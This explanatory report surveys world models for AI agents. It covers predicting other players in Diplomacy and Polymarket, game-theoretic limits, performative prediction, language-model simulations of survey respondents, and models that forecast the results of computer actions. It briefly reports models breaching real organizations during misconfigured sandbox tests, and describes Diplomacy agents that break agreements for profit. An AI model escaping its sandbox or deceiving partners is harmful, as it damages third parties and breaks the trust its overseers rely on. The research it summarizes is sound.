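Actions interact most in Diplomacy's movement phases, when units attack, block and support one another. In these phases, the model did no better than a crude rule that carries out the agent's orders and leaves other players' units where they are. That rule was right in 1.9% of cases. Two prompted models from the GPT-6 family, with no special training for the task, also failed to beat it.

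The whole-board score counts a prediction as wrong if even one unit is misplaced. A more lenient score, F1, gives credit for each unit whose owner, type and location are right and penalizes missing and false units. Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 97.7 out of 100 when given all orders and 84.3 when given only the agent's. Predicting that nothing would change scored 81.5, so the model added little without the other players' orders, even on the more lenient score.

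The fall is much smaller in Polymarket, partly because of how the researchers chose the test cases. In three-quarters of them, the agent starts by placing an order worth at least a tenth of the previous day's trading, which may be enough to move the price by itself. Knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only about one point in these cases, but by about 22 points in the remaining quarter, where the agent placed no order. A trader whose orders are small compared with the market is probably closer to the second situation, so the average gain of about six points would understate how much accuracy that trader loses by not knowing the others' orders.

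The model also has less accuracy to lose in Polymarket because, even when given every order, it has no record of the standing offers those orders will meet. Depending on those offers, the same purchase can move the price a lot or hardly at all. LightGBM, a conventional statistical method, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on both tasks after LightGBM was trained on all 687,000 available examples.

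### More data, larger models and longer histories

More training data improved predictions of how the world responds more than predictions of what others do. Ni and colleagues increased the training set for Qwen3-8B from 20,000 to 320,000 examples. In Diplomacy's movement phases, the model's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 87.7% when it knew all orders, but only from 1.8% to 1.9% when it knew just the agent's orders. In Polymarket, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.5% on the first task and from 60.2% to 65.2% on the second, which widened the gap between them from 5.3 to 7.3 percentage points.

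In Diplomacy, larger models were little better than smaller ones. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on 20,000 examples, had accuracies between 20.1% and 20.8% when given only the agent's orders. Giving Qwen3-1.7B up to ten earlier phases of the game never raised its accuracy in movement phases above 2%.

The researchers also had the models write down the other players' orders before predicting the board. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.8% to 22.9%. Having the rules engine work out the result of the predicted orders raised it only to 23.4%, so the model's errors came mostly from predicting the wrong orders rather than from misapplying the rules. It predicted 31% of the other players' individual orders correctly, compared with 46% for DipNet, a network that learned to imitate human players from many more games. Even at DipNet's rate, a model would predict all the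 orders for ten units correctly only about once in 2,400 attempts, assuming independent errors.

Most of these games had no messages between players, so Ni and colleagues ran a further test on games in which players negotiated. Adding the messages the agent had sent and received barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, which was 18.3% without them and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it reached 10.2% even when the researchers blanked out the messages' text. Nearly half of the test cases contained no messages, which limited the possible gain.

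These low scores don't measure how far the models are from the best possible prediction. If an opponent has two equally attractive moves and hides the choice, even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will name the wrong move half the time. An agent can still plan well if its model gives each move a 50% chance. Ni and colleagues recommend planning with such a distribution instead of a single prediction. But their Diplomacy scores count only the single predicted board, so we can't tell from them whether the models would give good probabilities.

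### Several steps ahead, and orders that nobody gave

Not knowing the other players' orders also makes errors grow faster along a rollout. Ni and colleagues took 500 five-phase sequences from recorded Diplomacy games. At each step, they gave Qwen3-8B either the true board or its own prediction from the previous step. The table shows the F1 score for the fifth board.

| Input at each step | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
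|---|---|---|
| The true board | 97.9 | 86.5 |
| The model's own prediction | 94.1 | 55.4 |

Feeding the model its own predictions lowered its score by about four points when it had all the orders and by 31 when it had only the agent's. With only the agent's orders, it did not predict the whole fifth board correctly in any of the 500 rollouts.

In Polymarket, a single price prediction for the whole day was more accurate than a rollout of 24 hourly predictions for both fine-tuned models, even though the rollout received fresh data on trading activity every hour. Neither method had a smaller average price error than assuming the price would stay the same. The models could give some indication of the price's direction, but not a useful estimate of how far it would move.

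An agent that tests actions also needs to predict the results of orders that nobody gave. In Diplomacy, the rules engine makes it possible to check these predictions. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's recorded orders, for instance by changing one unit's order or making every unit hold its position. They kept the other players' orders fixed and compared the predicted change in the next board with the true one. When the new orders made no difference to the true board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 60% of cases if it was given only the agent's orders, and in 29% if it was given everybody's.

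Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the model has to fill in the missing orders and may do so differently for the original and the changed action. The predicted difference then mixes the effect of the agent's action with the effect of a change in the others' assumed orders. Since Diplomacy players write their orders in secret, a last-minute change by one player can't affect the others' orders in that phase. A planner could therefore sample several possible sets of the others' orders and test every candidate action against the same sets. This method fails in a market, where traders can see an order and respond within the hour.

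A less direct test in Polymarket indicates that a model may forecast prices well without reliably predicting how an order would change them. The researchers reversed an agent's orders, turning purchases into sales, and checked whether the predicted price moved in the direction expected from average past responses. It did so in about 52% of cases for the fine-tuned models and 94% for GPT-6-Luna, though GPT-6-Luna was much less accurate at forecasting recorded prices. The fine-tuned models often predicted little or no response. They may have learned signals that accompany a large order without learning what the order does. The evidence is only suggestive, because past price responses don't establish what any particular order would have caused.

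### Plans that succeed only inside the model

Ni and colleagues then tested whole plans over ten phases of Diplomacy. A plan succeeded if the agent ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet chose the agent's orders and, in the real game, also played the six opponents. When the agent played directly in the rules engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games.

In a second version, the agent played inside Qwen3-8B, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the engine. When the model supplied the opponents' behaviour itself, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of games inside the model, but only 42.2% of the same plans succeeded in the engine. When DipNet supplied the opponents' orders inside the model, the figures were 55.6% and 50.6%.

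The model probably overestimated the plan's success because its simulated opponents were too easy to play against. The agent followed the same DipNet policy everywhere, so the overestimate didn't come from a planner searching for plans the model overrated. The replay was also a strict test, because the agent couldn't change its orders when the real board departed from the predicted one. An agent that restarted its predictions from the real board after each phase might do better than 42%. But if it had used the model to decide whether to start the plan, it would have relied on an estimated 83% chance of success.

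A further test did let the agent search. At each movement phase, DipNet proposed several sets of orders, the world model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the best prediction. When the opponents' orders were known, more candidates led to larger real gains. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as the rules engine. When the opponents' orders were unknown, adding candidates kept raising the predicted gain but not the real gain. As with the delivery routes, the agent was picking candidates whose gains the model overestimated.

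Games played inside the model were more useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the agent's orders in successful games, then played 200 test games in the engine with each version.

| Training games | Success in the engine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 inside the model | 43.0% |
| 1,000 of each | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 inside the model | 47.5% |

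Adding games from the world model to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding the same number of real games, though each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Wrong predictions probably matter less here because DipNet chose the orders, and its response to a wrongly predicted board can still be a useful example of how to play. Another policy started from the weights of the world model trained on 320,000 examples. After training on 1,000 real games, it succeeded in 59.5% of tests, close to DipNet's 61.0%.

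All the planning tests used the same opponents, who always give the same orders in a given position. Such opponents are fully predictable in principle, while people and learning agents may change their play once they notice a pattern. The study also covers only two event worlds, and plans could be checked in only one of them.

### Playing well without predicting everyone

In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an anonymous online league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to estimate what each player was likely to do. It chose an action that did well against those estimates, then wrote messages to match the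 moves it planned.

Cicero's success is compatible with the low scores of the fine-tuned models. Its human rivals didn't know one another's orders either, so it only had to handle that uncertainty better than they did. It also negotiated, so it could propose moves and influence what others would do as well as predict it. But predicting better than competitors isn't enough for a safety test. A trading agent that does so may make money on average and still approve an order that causes a crash.

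### When rational opponents can't learn to predict each other

Some of this uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Foster and Young proved in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001) that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot all learn to predict one another, whatever learning method they use.

Their example is matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the coins match; otherwise B wins. If both know that the prize is always one dollar, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads and tails with equal probability. Neither can foresee the other's next choice, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, so rationality and prediction are compatible.

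The difficulty begins when the prizes depend on the outcome and neither player knows how much the other values them. Suppose A expects tails and therefore plays tails. If B predicts this, B plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a rational player randomizes only when both choices have exactly the same expected value.

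For example, let B value a win with tails at 1 and a win with heads at 1.3. If B gives A a probability q of playing heads, the two choices are equally good only when

q × 1 = (1 − q) × 1.3,

which gives q = 0.5652 to four decimal places. If B instead predicts 0.57, tails is worth 0.57 and heads 0.559, so B plays tails for certain. B's prediction comes from a finite history of play, so only finitely many values are possible at any moment, while the values of the prizes can vary continuously. The chance that a prediction happens to produce an exact tie is zero. Nobody randomizes, and at least one player predicts badly.

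This argument covers players who care only about the present round. Foster and Young extend it to players who also value future rounds. The theorem assumes that:

- the players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from observed actions;
- each player's payoffs contain small random differences, which are fixed before play begins and which only that player knows;
- the underlying game has two players with opposed interests, and every equilibrium requires both to use all their actions with some probability.

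Then, with probability one, at least one agent never learns to predict the others. In the published version, Foster and Young say that the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds, so some rounds may still be predictable.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more optimistic result in 1993, showing that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games such as matching pennies. If each player starts by assuming that the other randomizes at a fixed rate, each responds by choosing heads or tails for certain, which contradicts the other's assumption.

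The theorem doesn't explain the models' failures in Diplomacy, because the players in the recorded games were people, not perfectly rational agents, and they couldn't respond to a model trained on their games years later. The theorem becomes relevant when agents with conflicting aims act on predictions of one another. It concerns the players' own predictions, so an outside observer might still find stable averages, such as how often each player chooses heads over thousands of rounds. Such averages can help an exchange estimate its total trading volume, but they don't help a trader predict a rival's next order.

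### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent can also make its own forecast wrong by acting on it, even if nobody is trying to outwit it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they concern. In its example, a bank charges a high interest rate because it predicts that a borrower may default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. A model trained on old records can't show this shift, because the records come from a time when nobody acted on its predictions.

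Predictions can also influence markets. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites mathematical models that influence stock traders and house-price estimates from the property company Zillow that affect sale prices. The effect can be stronger when many agents share a world model. If 1,000 trading agents predict that a share will rise, and each tests a small purchase in the model assuming the others will do nothing, their combined orders can push the price far above what any of them predicted.

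Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining the model on new data. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to the model's forecasts. Suppose a navigation service forecasts a delay of f minutes on a bridge, and the real delay is 30 − 0.5f because some drivers avoid the bridge. A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 15. If the service then forecasts 15, the delay is 22.5. If it keeps using the last delay as its next forecast, the following delays are 18.75 and about 20.6, and they approach 20 minutes, where the forecast and the real delay are equal.

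If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 − 1.5f, a forecast of 20 minutes would still come true. But a service that starts with a forecast of 22 gets delays of 17, 24.5 and 13.25, each further from 20 than the last. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

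The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that, as the bridge illustrates, some forecast will match the outcome it causes as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) strengthened this reply by proving that an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts from observed reactions, even if those reactions jump suddenly, provided that the forecasts may include some randomness.

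However, calibrated forecasts can be of little use here. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank if a trusted forecaster gives it no chance of failing, and all withdraw it if the forecaster calls failure certain. If the forecast is 50%, enough of them withdraw that the bank fails half the time. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all perfectly calibrated, but the 50% forecast gives no information about which banks will fail. Perdomo proves more generally that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank example, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, so an agent rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to avoid ruining the bank.

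### Commitments, shared plans and conventions

One reply to these difficulties is that actors can make themselves predictable. If three of the six Diplomacy opponents made binding commitments to particular orders, the agent would have to predict only the other three. Its chance of predicting all six correctly would rise from 26% to 51%.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built agents that can agree in pairs, before each turn, on a contract that restricts their next moves. The agents choose contracts by simulating what might happen under each one, with the partner's moves restricted and everyone else's drawn from a learned policy. When contracts were binding and specified every move of both partners, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't. Binding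 contracts that only ruled out attacks on each other gave an advantage of up to 56%.

Without enforcement, the agreements made the agents easier to exploit. Kramár and colleagues added agents that accepted contracts and then broke them when this seemed profitable. Even simple versions of these agents won almost three times as often as agents that kept their word. An honest agent that uses the contract to predict its partner's next move does worse when the partner breaks the contract, because it has planned for a different move.

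Actors whose interests agree, such as the robots that share one reward, don't need enforcement. Conventions can also hold without it among strangers. If a driver expects everyone else to keep to the right, doing the same is safest, so drivers who predict this behavior help make the prediction true. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who correctly predicts the other's move and plays the best response makes the other's prediction wrong.

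An agent also has to learn the convention its partners use. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a Diplomacy program trained only by playing against itself did poorly with several human players, even in games without messages, because its habits didn't fit human norms. They therefore penalized Cicero during training for straying too far from human behaviour. Conventions are less reliable in rare situations, such as a power cut that turns off hundreds of traffic lights, because people have had little chance to learn what others will do.

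When interests conflict, an agent's promise is reliable only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose an agent would gain 10 by breaking an agreement, has a 50% chance of being caught, and would lose 30 in future dealings if caught. The expected loss is 15, so it does better to keep the agreement. If it could gain 20, or had no future dealings to lose, it would do better to break the agreement.

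Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of deterrence by having agents retaliate against partners that broke agreements. When most agents retaliated, simple cheats won less often than agents that kept their agreements. A cheat that adapted to retaliation learned to break agreements only very rarely, but kept a slight advantage. Retaliating also hurt the agents that did it, so agents that continued learning might gradually stop, making cheating advantageous again.

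## Language-model agents used to simulate human societies

A government considering a new tax needs to predict how people will react, much as a Diplomacy player needs to predict what the other six players will do, but with millions of people instead of six. One approach is to simulate those people with language-model agents, each given a description of somebody's life or opinions. Researchers present a policy, product or message to all the agents and treat their combined response as a forecast. The agents together serve as the world model for testing that action.

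*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces agent-based simulations of societies back to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. Agents in these models followed simple rules, which critics considered crude and often based on little more than the modeller's intuition. Language models can replace the rules with something that looks more like human reasoning, but researchers still have to show that real people would behave as the agents do.

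### How researchers build simulated people

Many recent tests use digital twins, each of which simulates one real person. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the US polling organisation built thousands of them:

1. Each twin has a written profile of a real survey respondent, with details such as age, income, religion and past votes, plus 71 variables from an earlier political survey.
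2. A language model instructed to act as a social scientist adds observations that the profile implies but doesn't state.
3. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, answers a new survey as that person, one question at a time. Each answer goes back into the prompt, so that later answers can be consistent with it.
4. The researchers weight and add up the twins' answers as they would those of real respondents.

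Unlike Pew's twins, the agents in a simulated society talk, trade or post messages in a shared environment, and each one stores events in a memory that it consults when it plans. One agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can spread as they do between linked units in StarCraft. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists one simulation of social media with a million agents.

### From believable characters to real people

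*Generative Agents* (2023) made the approach widely known with Smallville, a virtual town whose inhabitants remembered events, made plans and talked to one another. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the agents and asked 100 people to compare the believability of answers from four versions of an agent and from a human writer. Believable answers don't show that an agent can predict what a real person would do.

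Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared simulated people with real ones. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants then completed surveys and experiments. Two weeks later they repeated them, so that the study could measure how consistent their own answers were. The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this meant that the simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own, not that 85% of the simulations' answers were right.

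A revised version from late 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
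| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the best simulation's score of 72.8 by people's own consistency of 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone, without any simulation, scores 75% on the same scale. The best simulation covers about two-thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency, while simulations based on demographic details cover only about a twentieth.

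Much of the gain probably comes from related information in the profile. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even after the team removed questions that overlapped with the interview. In five economic games played for real money, the richer profiles didn't help, and no simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. The participants answered in 2024, two years before the model's release, so the study doesn't test forecasts of future opinion. Three of its authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

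### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on questions less closely related to their profiles. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and online privacy. The studies measured 164 outcomes.

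The researchers scored accuracy by dividing the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the score is 0.83. For each question, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
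|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The detailed profiles improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographic details might both answer 3, while twins with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins with full profiles show which person feels less in control.

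Many users need only the average answer, but averaging over a large group does not always cancel out errors about individuals. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the twins' results differed from those of three real surveys by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. Random sampling would explain only about one point, because each survey had thousands of respondents. Most of the difference must therefore come from correlated errors, which adding more twins can't remove. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of their twins' answers was about as accurate as the average from ten randomly chosen people.

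Pew's twins did especially badly on some current topics. Only 3% said they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of US adults. They also put President Trump's approval at 46% when it was 34%, despite years of published polls. The General Social Survey may be an easier test because its questions cover long-standing attitudes.

### Four recurring faults

The simulated people are too alike. Peng and colleagues found that twins varied less than real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with real respondents. Part of the reason may be that a model gives each person the most likely answer for someone of that type. In reality, 58% of Republicans and people who lean Republican view Israel favourably,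 compared with 95% among Pew's twins. If every simulated Republican gave the most likely answer, the figure would be 100%.

Park and colleagues measured how far richer profiles reduce this and other distortions.

| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
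| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer profiles removed roughly half of each distortion. Newer models aren't necessarily better at preserving the spread, since the older GPT-4o lost little of it when simulating people from demographic details.

A second fault is that accuracy varies between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Pew's average error was 12.5 points for White adults and 15.1 for Black adults. The twins also exaggerated what distinguishes a group. 97% of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of real ones. Better profiles can reduce some of the gaps in accuracy. In Park and colleagues' study, the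 gap between the best and worst predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which equals the gap between those groups in people's own consistency.

Results also depend on the prompt and the model. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer as different personas and found that small changes in wording changed the answers. Overall accuracy may be less sensitive, since Peng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the full profiles with summaries a tenth as long. But when Pew ran some questions with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is and Claude made it look more moderate.

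Finally, respondents simulated by language models are too knowledgeable and too certain. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 98% of simulated respondents correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of adults. On opinion questions, the simulated respondents chose "not sure" 4% of the time, compared with 16% for real people, even though their instructions said that it was realistic not to know things.

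Models' training data may also include reports of the experiments they are used to predict. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment and none in a new version. A simulation that reproduces a classic finding may therefore only be repeating published results. This complicates tests such as *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs published experiments, though even there the simulated participants fell short of reproducing human behaviour.

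### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Someone choosing between two messages needs to know the difference between their effects, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 44%, but a simulation shows a rise from 52% to 60%. The simulated levels are 12 and 16 points too high, and the simulated effect is twice the true one, but the simulation correctly shows that the message helps.

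The largest test of such simulations, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses in each experimental condition, and the researchers compared the conditions to get predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public before the model's training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain all of the success.

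But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, even with the best profiles, the predicted effects were too large by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

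The simulations can also show effects where there may be none. In one of the five experiments, the real effect was tiny and not statistically significant, but simulations based on demographic details showed a clear positive effect and those based on survey answers showed a clear negative one.

Choosing the best of many messages is harder than distinguishing strong effects from weak ones, because the messages may differ little and a search tends to select those whose effects the model overestimates. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and measured effects in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions. The model's predictions were still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts, and combining them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

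Training on human behaviour could improve these results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies kept out of training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of real responses.

### Predicting how a society develops

A simulation of people who influence one another can get every average right and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose ten people are thinking of joining a protest. The first will go alone, the second will go if at least one other person does, the third if at least two do, and so on. The first brings in the second, then the third, until all ten have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described models of this kind in 1978.

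These ten thresholds run from 0 to 9 and average 4.5. If a simulation keeps that average but shrinks the spread to 87% of its true size, as Park and colleagues' best simulation did, the lowest threshold rises from 0 to about 0.6. Nobody is then willing to go first, so the simulated protest never starts. Over many steps, losing a few unusual people can therefore matter more than a large error in the average.

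*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that over a long simulation, agents' memory deteriorates and their behaviour can become more uniform. It also warns that agents may replay real events from their training data instead of responding to the simulated ones. If officials publish a simulation's forecast, people may react to it in ways that change the outcome, an effect known as performative prediction.

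A simulation may reproduce a known social pattern through the wrong cause. In Schelling's model, segregation arises from residents' preferences about their neighbours, but Larooij and Törnberg note that discriminatory lending and other institutional causes can produce the same pattern. A simulation based only on preferences would show no effect from a ban on discriminatory lending, even though the ban could have a large effect in the real city.

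### The dispute over validation

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can overcome the main obstacles, including lack of variety, bias, and failure in unfamiliar situations. For now, they recommend using simulations cautiously in pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm because a study with real people follows. Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments support this use, and Park and colleagues' results show that better profiles can reduce several of the faults. However, Peng and colleagues' results suggest that more information about a person may not be enough.

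Larooij and Törnberg's criticism mainly concerns agents that interact. They found that many studies relied only on judgments of whether the agents seemed believable. In their view, even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that a simulation's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose. They add that language models make the problem worse because researchers can't trace why an agent acted as it did, and so can't easily identify what caused a pattern.

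The large tests by Park, Peng, Ashokkumar and their colleagues, and by Pew, don't address this criticism because none of them let the simulated people influence one another over time. The defenders have good evidence that simulations can rank interventions in survey experiments, but the critics' objection still applies to forecasts of whole societies. A direct test would record a simulation's forecast for a real community before a policy takes effect and compare it with what happens over the following months.

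*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes replacing people with simulations as unreliable and studies ways to combine model predictions with human data. For example, a polling company with profiles of 100,000 people could put a new question to 500 of them and simulate answers for all 100,000. The company could then use the 500 real answers to estimate the simulation's average error and correct for it. If the correlation between real and simulated answers is r, the result is at most about as precise as an ordinary survey of 500/(1 − r²) people. That is only 521 people with Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, and about 780 with a correlation of 0.6.

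## Language-model agents that predict an action's result before taking it

A language model can predict how a computer will respond to a command, much as it can predict how a person will answer a survey question. Agents built on language models now use websites, type commands into terminals and call software tools, and a single action can delete files, send confidential data or spend money. Given the current screen and a proposed action, a language model can write out a prediction of the next screen. The agent, or a separate program, can then judge whether that result would do harm.

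### How a language model becomes a world model

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. If the text is a log of an agent's work, this training teaches both how to act and what actions do, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains. For a log that starts with an observation o₀ and then alternates between actions a and further observations o, the probability is

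P(log) = P(o₀) × Π P(a_t | log so far) × P(o_{t+1} | log so far, a_t).

The first factor after the product sign is a policy and the second is a world model, so one network can work as an agent when the next entry is an action and as a world model when it is a result.

The form of the prediction depends on the software. For a terminal, the model writes the lines that would appear after a command, and for a tool, it writes the tool's output. For a web page, it usually writes an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. The prediction also has to account for earlier steps. If the agent changed folders ten commands ago, the next file listing has to show the new folder's contents.

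*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models that Alibaba's Qwen team built to predict the results of agents' actions. They cover seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones, desktop computers and terminals. The team collected more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real software. The models first learned from the raw records, then learned to reason about the next result before writing it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that matched the real output. The team reports that its models outperform leading general-purpose models on a benchmark it built from real interactions.

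The Qwen team uses these models mainly to train agents rather than to check individual actions. For example, a developer can ask a model to simulate a terminal with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a large program downloads completely and then fails to install. An agent can then practise handling such failures without a real disk being full. The team also thinks the models could be useful where practising on the real system is impossible, for example because the actions are irreversible.

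### Predicting a result or running it in a copy

A developer can run the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, instead of predicting its result. Before an agent deletes old log files, for example, a program can copy the file system, run the command on the copy and list the files that disappear. The real software produces this result, so the one-step error is zero as long as the copy matches the original.

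But a sandbox contains only what its builders can copy. It can show that an email would leave with a confidential attachment, but not what the recipient would do next. A company usually can't copy its bank's payment system or a supplier's website either. A language model can still predict results in these cases, based on similar systems in its training data, though nobody can be sure the predictions are right. Agents can also affect real systems if the sandbox doesn't isolate them properly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

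### Accurate in structured worlds, less so in a shop

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well small language models predict text environments. They fine-tuned two models on tens of thousands of GPT-4o's interactions with each environment. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Environment | Next result exactly right | Replayed success relative to ordinary success |
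|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

For the last column, agents worked through each task inside the world model, and the researchers then replayed their actions in the real environment. Seven agents completed an average of 30.2% of the shop tasks when they acted directly in the real environment and 20.1% when the researchers replayed actions chosen in simulation, a ratio of 0.67. With the other fine-tuned model, the ratio was 0.76. The ratio compares overall success rates, so it doesn't show how often simulation and reality agreed on individual tasks. TextWorld has a high ratio but a low score for exact predictions, partly because different wordings can describe the same state.

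Household tasks and science experiments follow fixed rules that a model can learn, but a shop's search results depend on what the shop sells, which the model can't infer from the agent's query. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This is a form of re-anchoring, in which the real system supplies the facts the model can't infer and the model only has to predict what follows from them.

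The world model's accuracy also depended on which agent used it. In the science environment, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's records had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions differed from those in the records. Training on the same number of records from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. A world model shared by a group of agents therefore needs training data that covers how all of them behave, including the weaker ones.

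Placing an order in the shop ends the task, so Li and colleagues could also directly test whether it helps to check an irreversible action first. They had the agents simulate each purchase and place the order only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks per task, success rose for all seven agents, from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 51.0% to 53.3% for GPT-5. Allowing up to 50 checks helped some agents further but halved GPT-4 Turbo's gain. The researchers' explanation is that repeated checks change the history the agent uses to choose its next action, and so lead it into unfamiliar situations.

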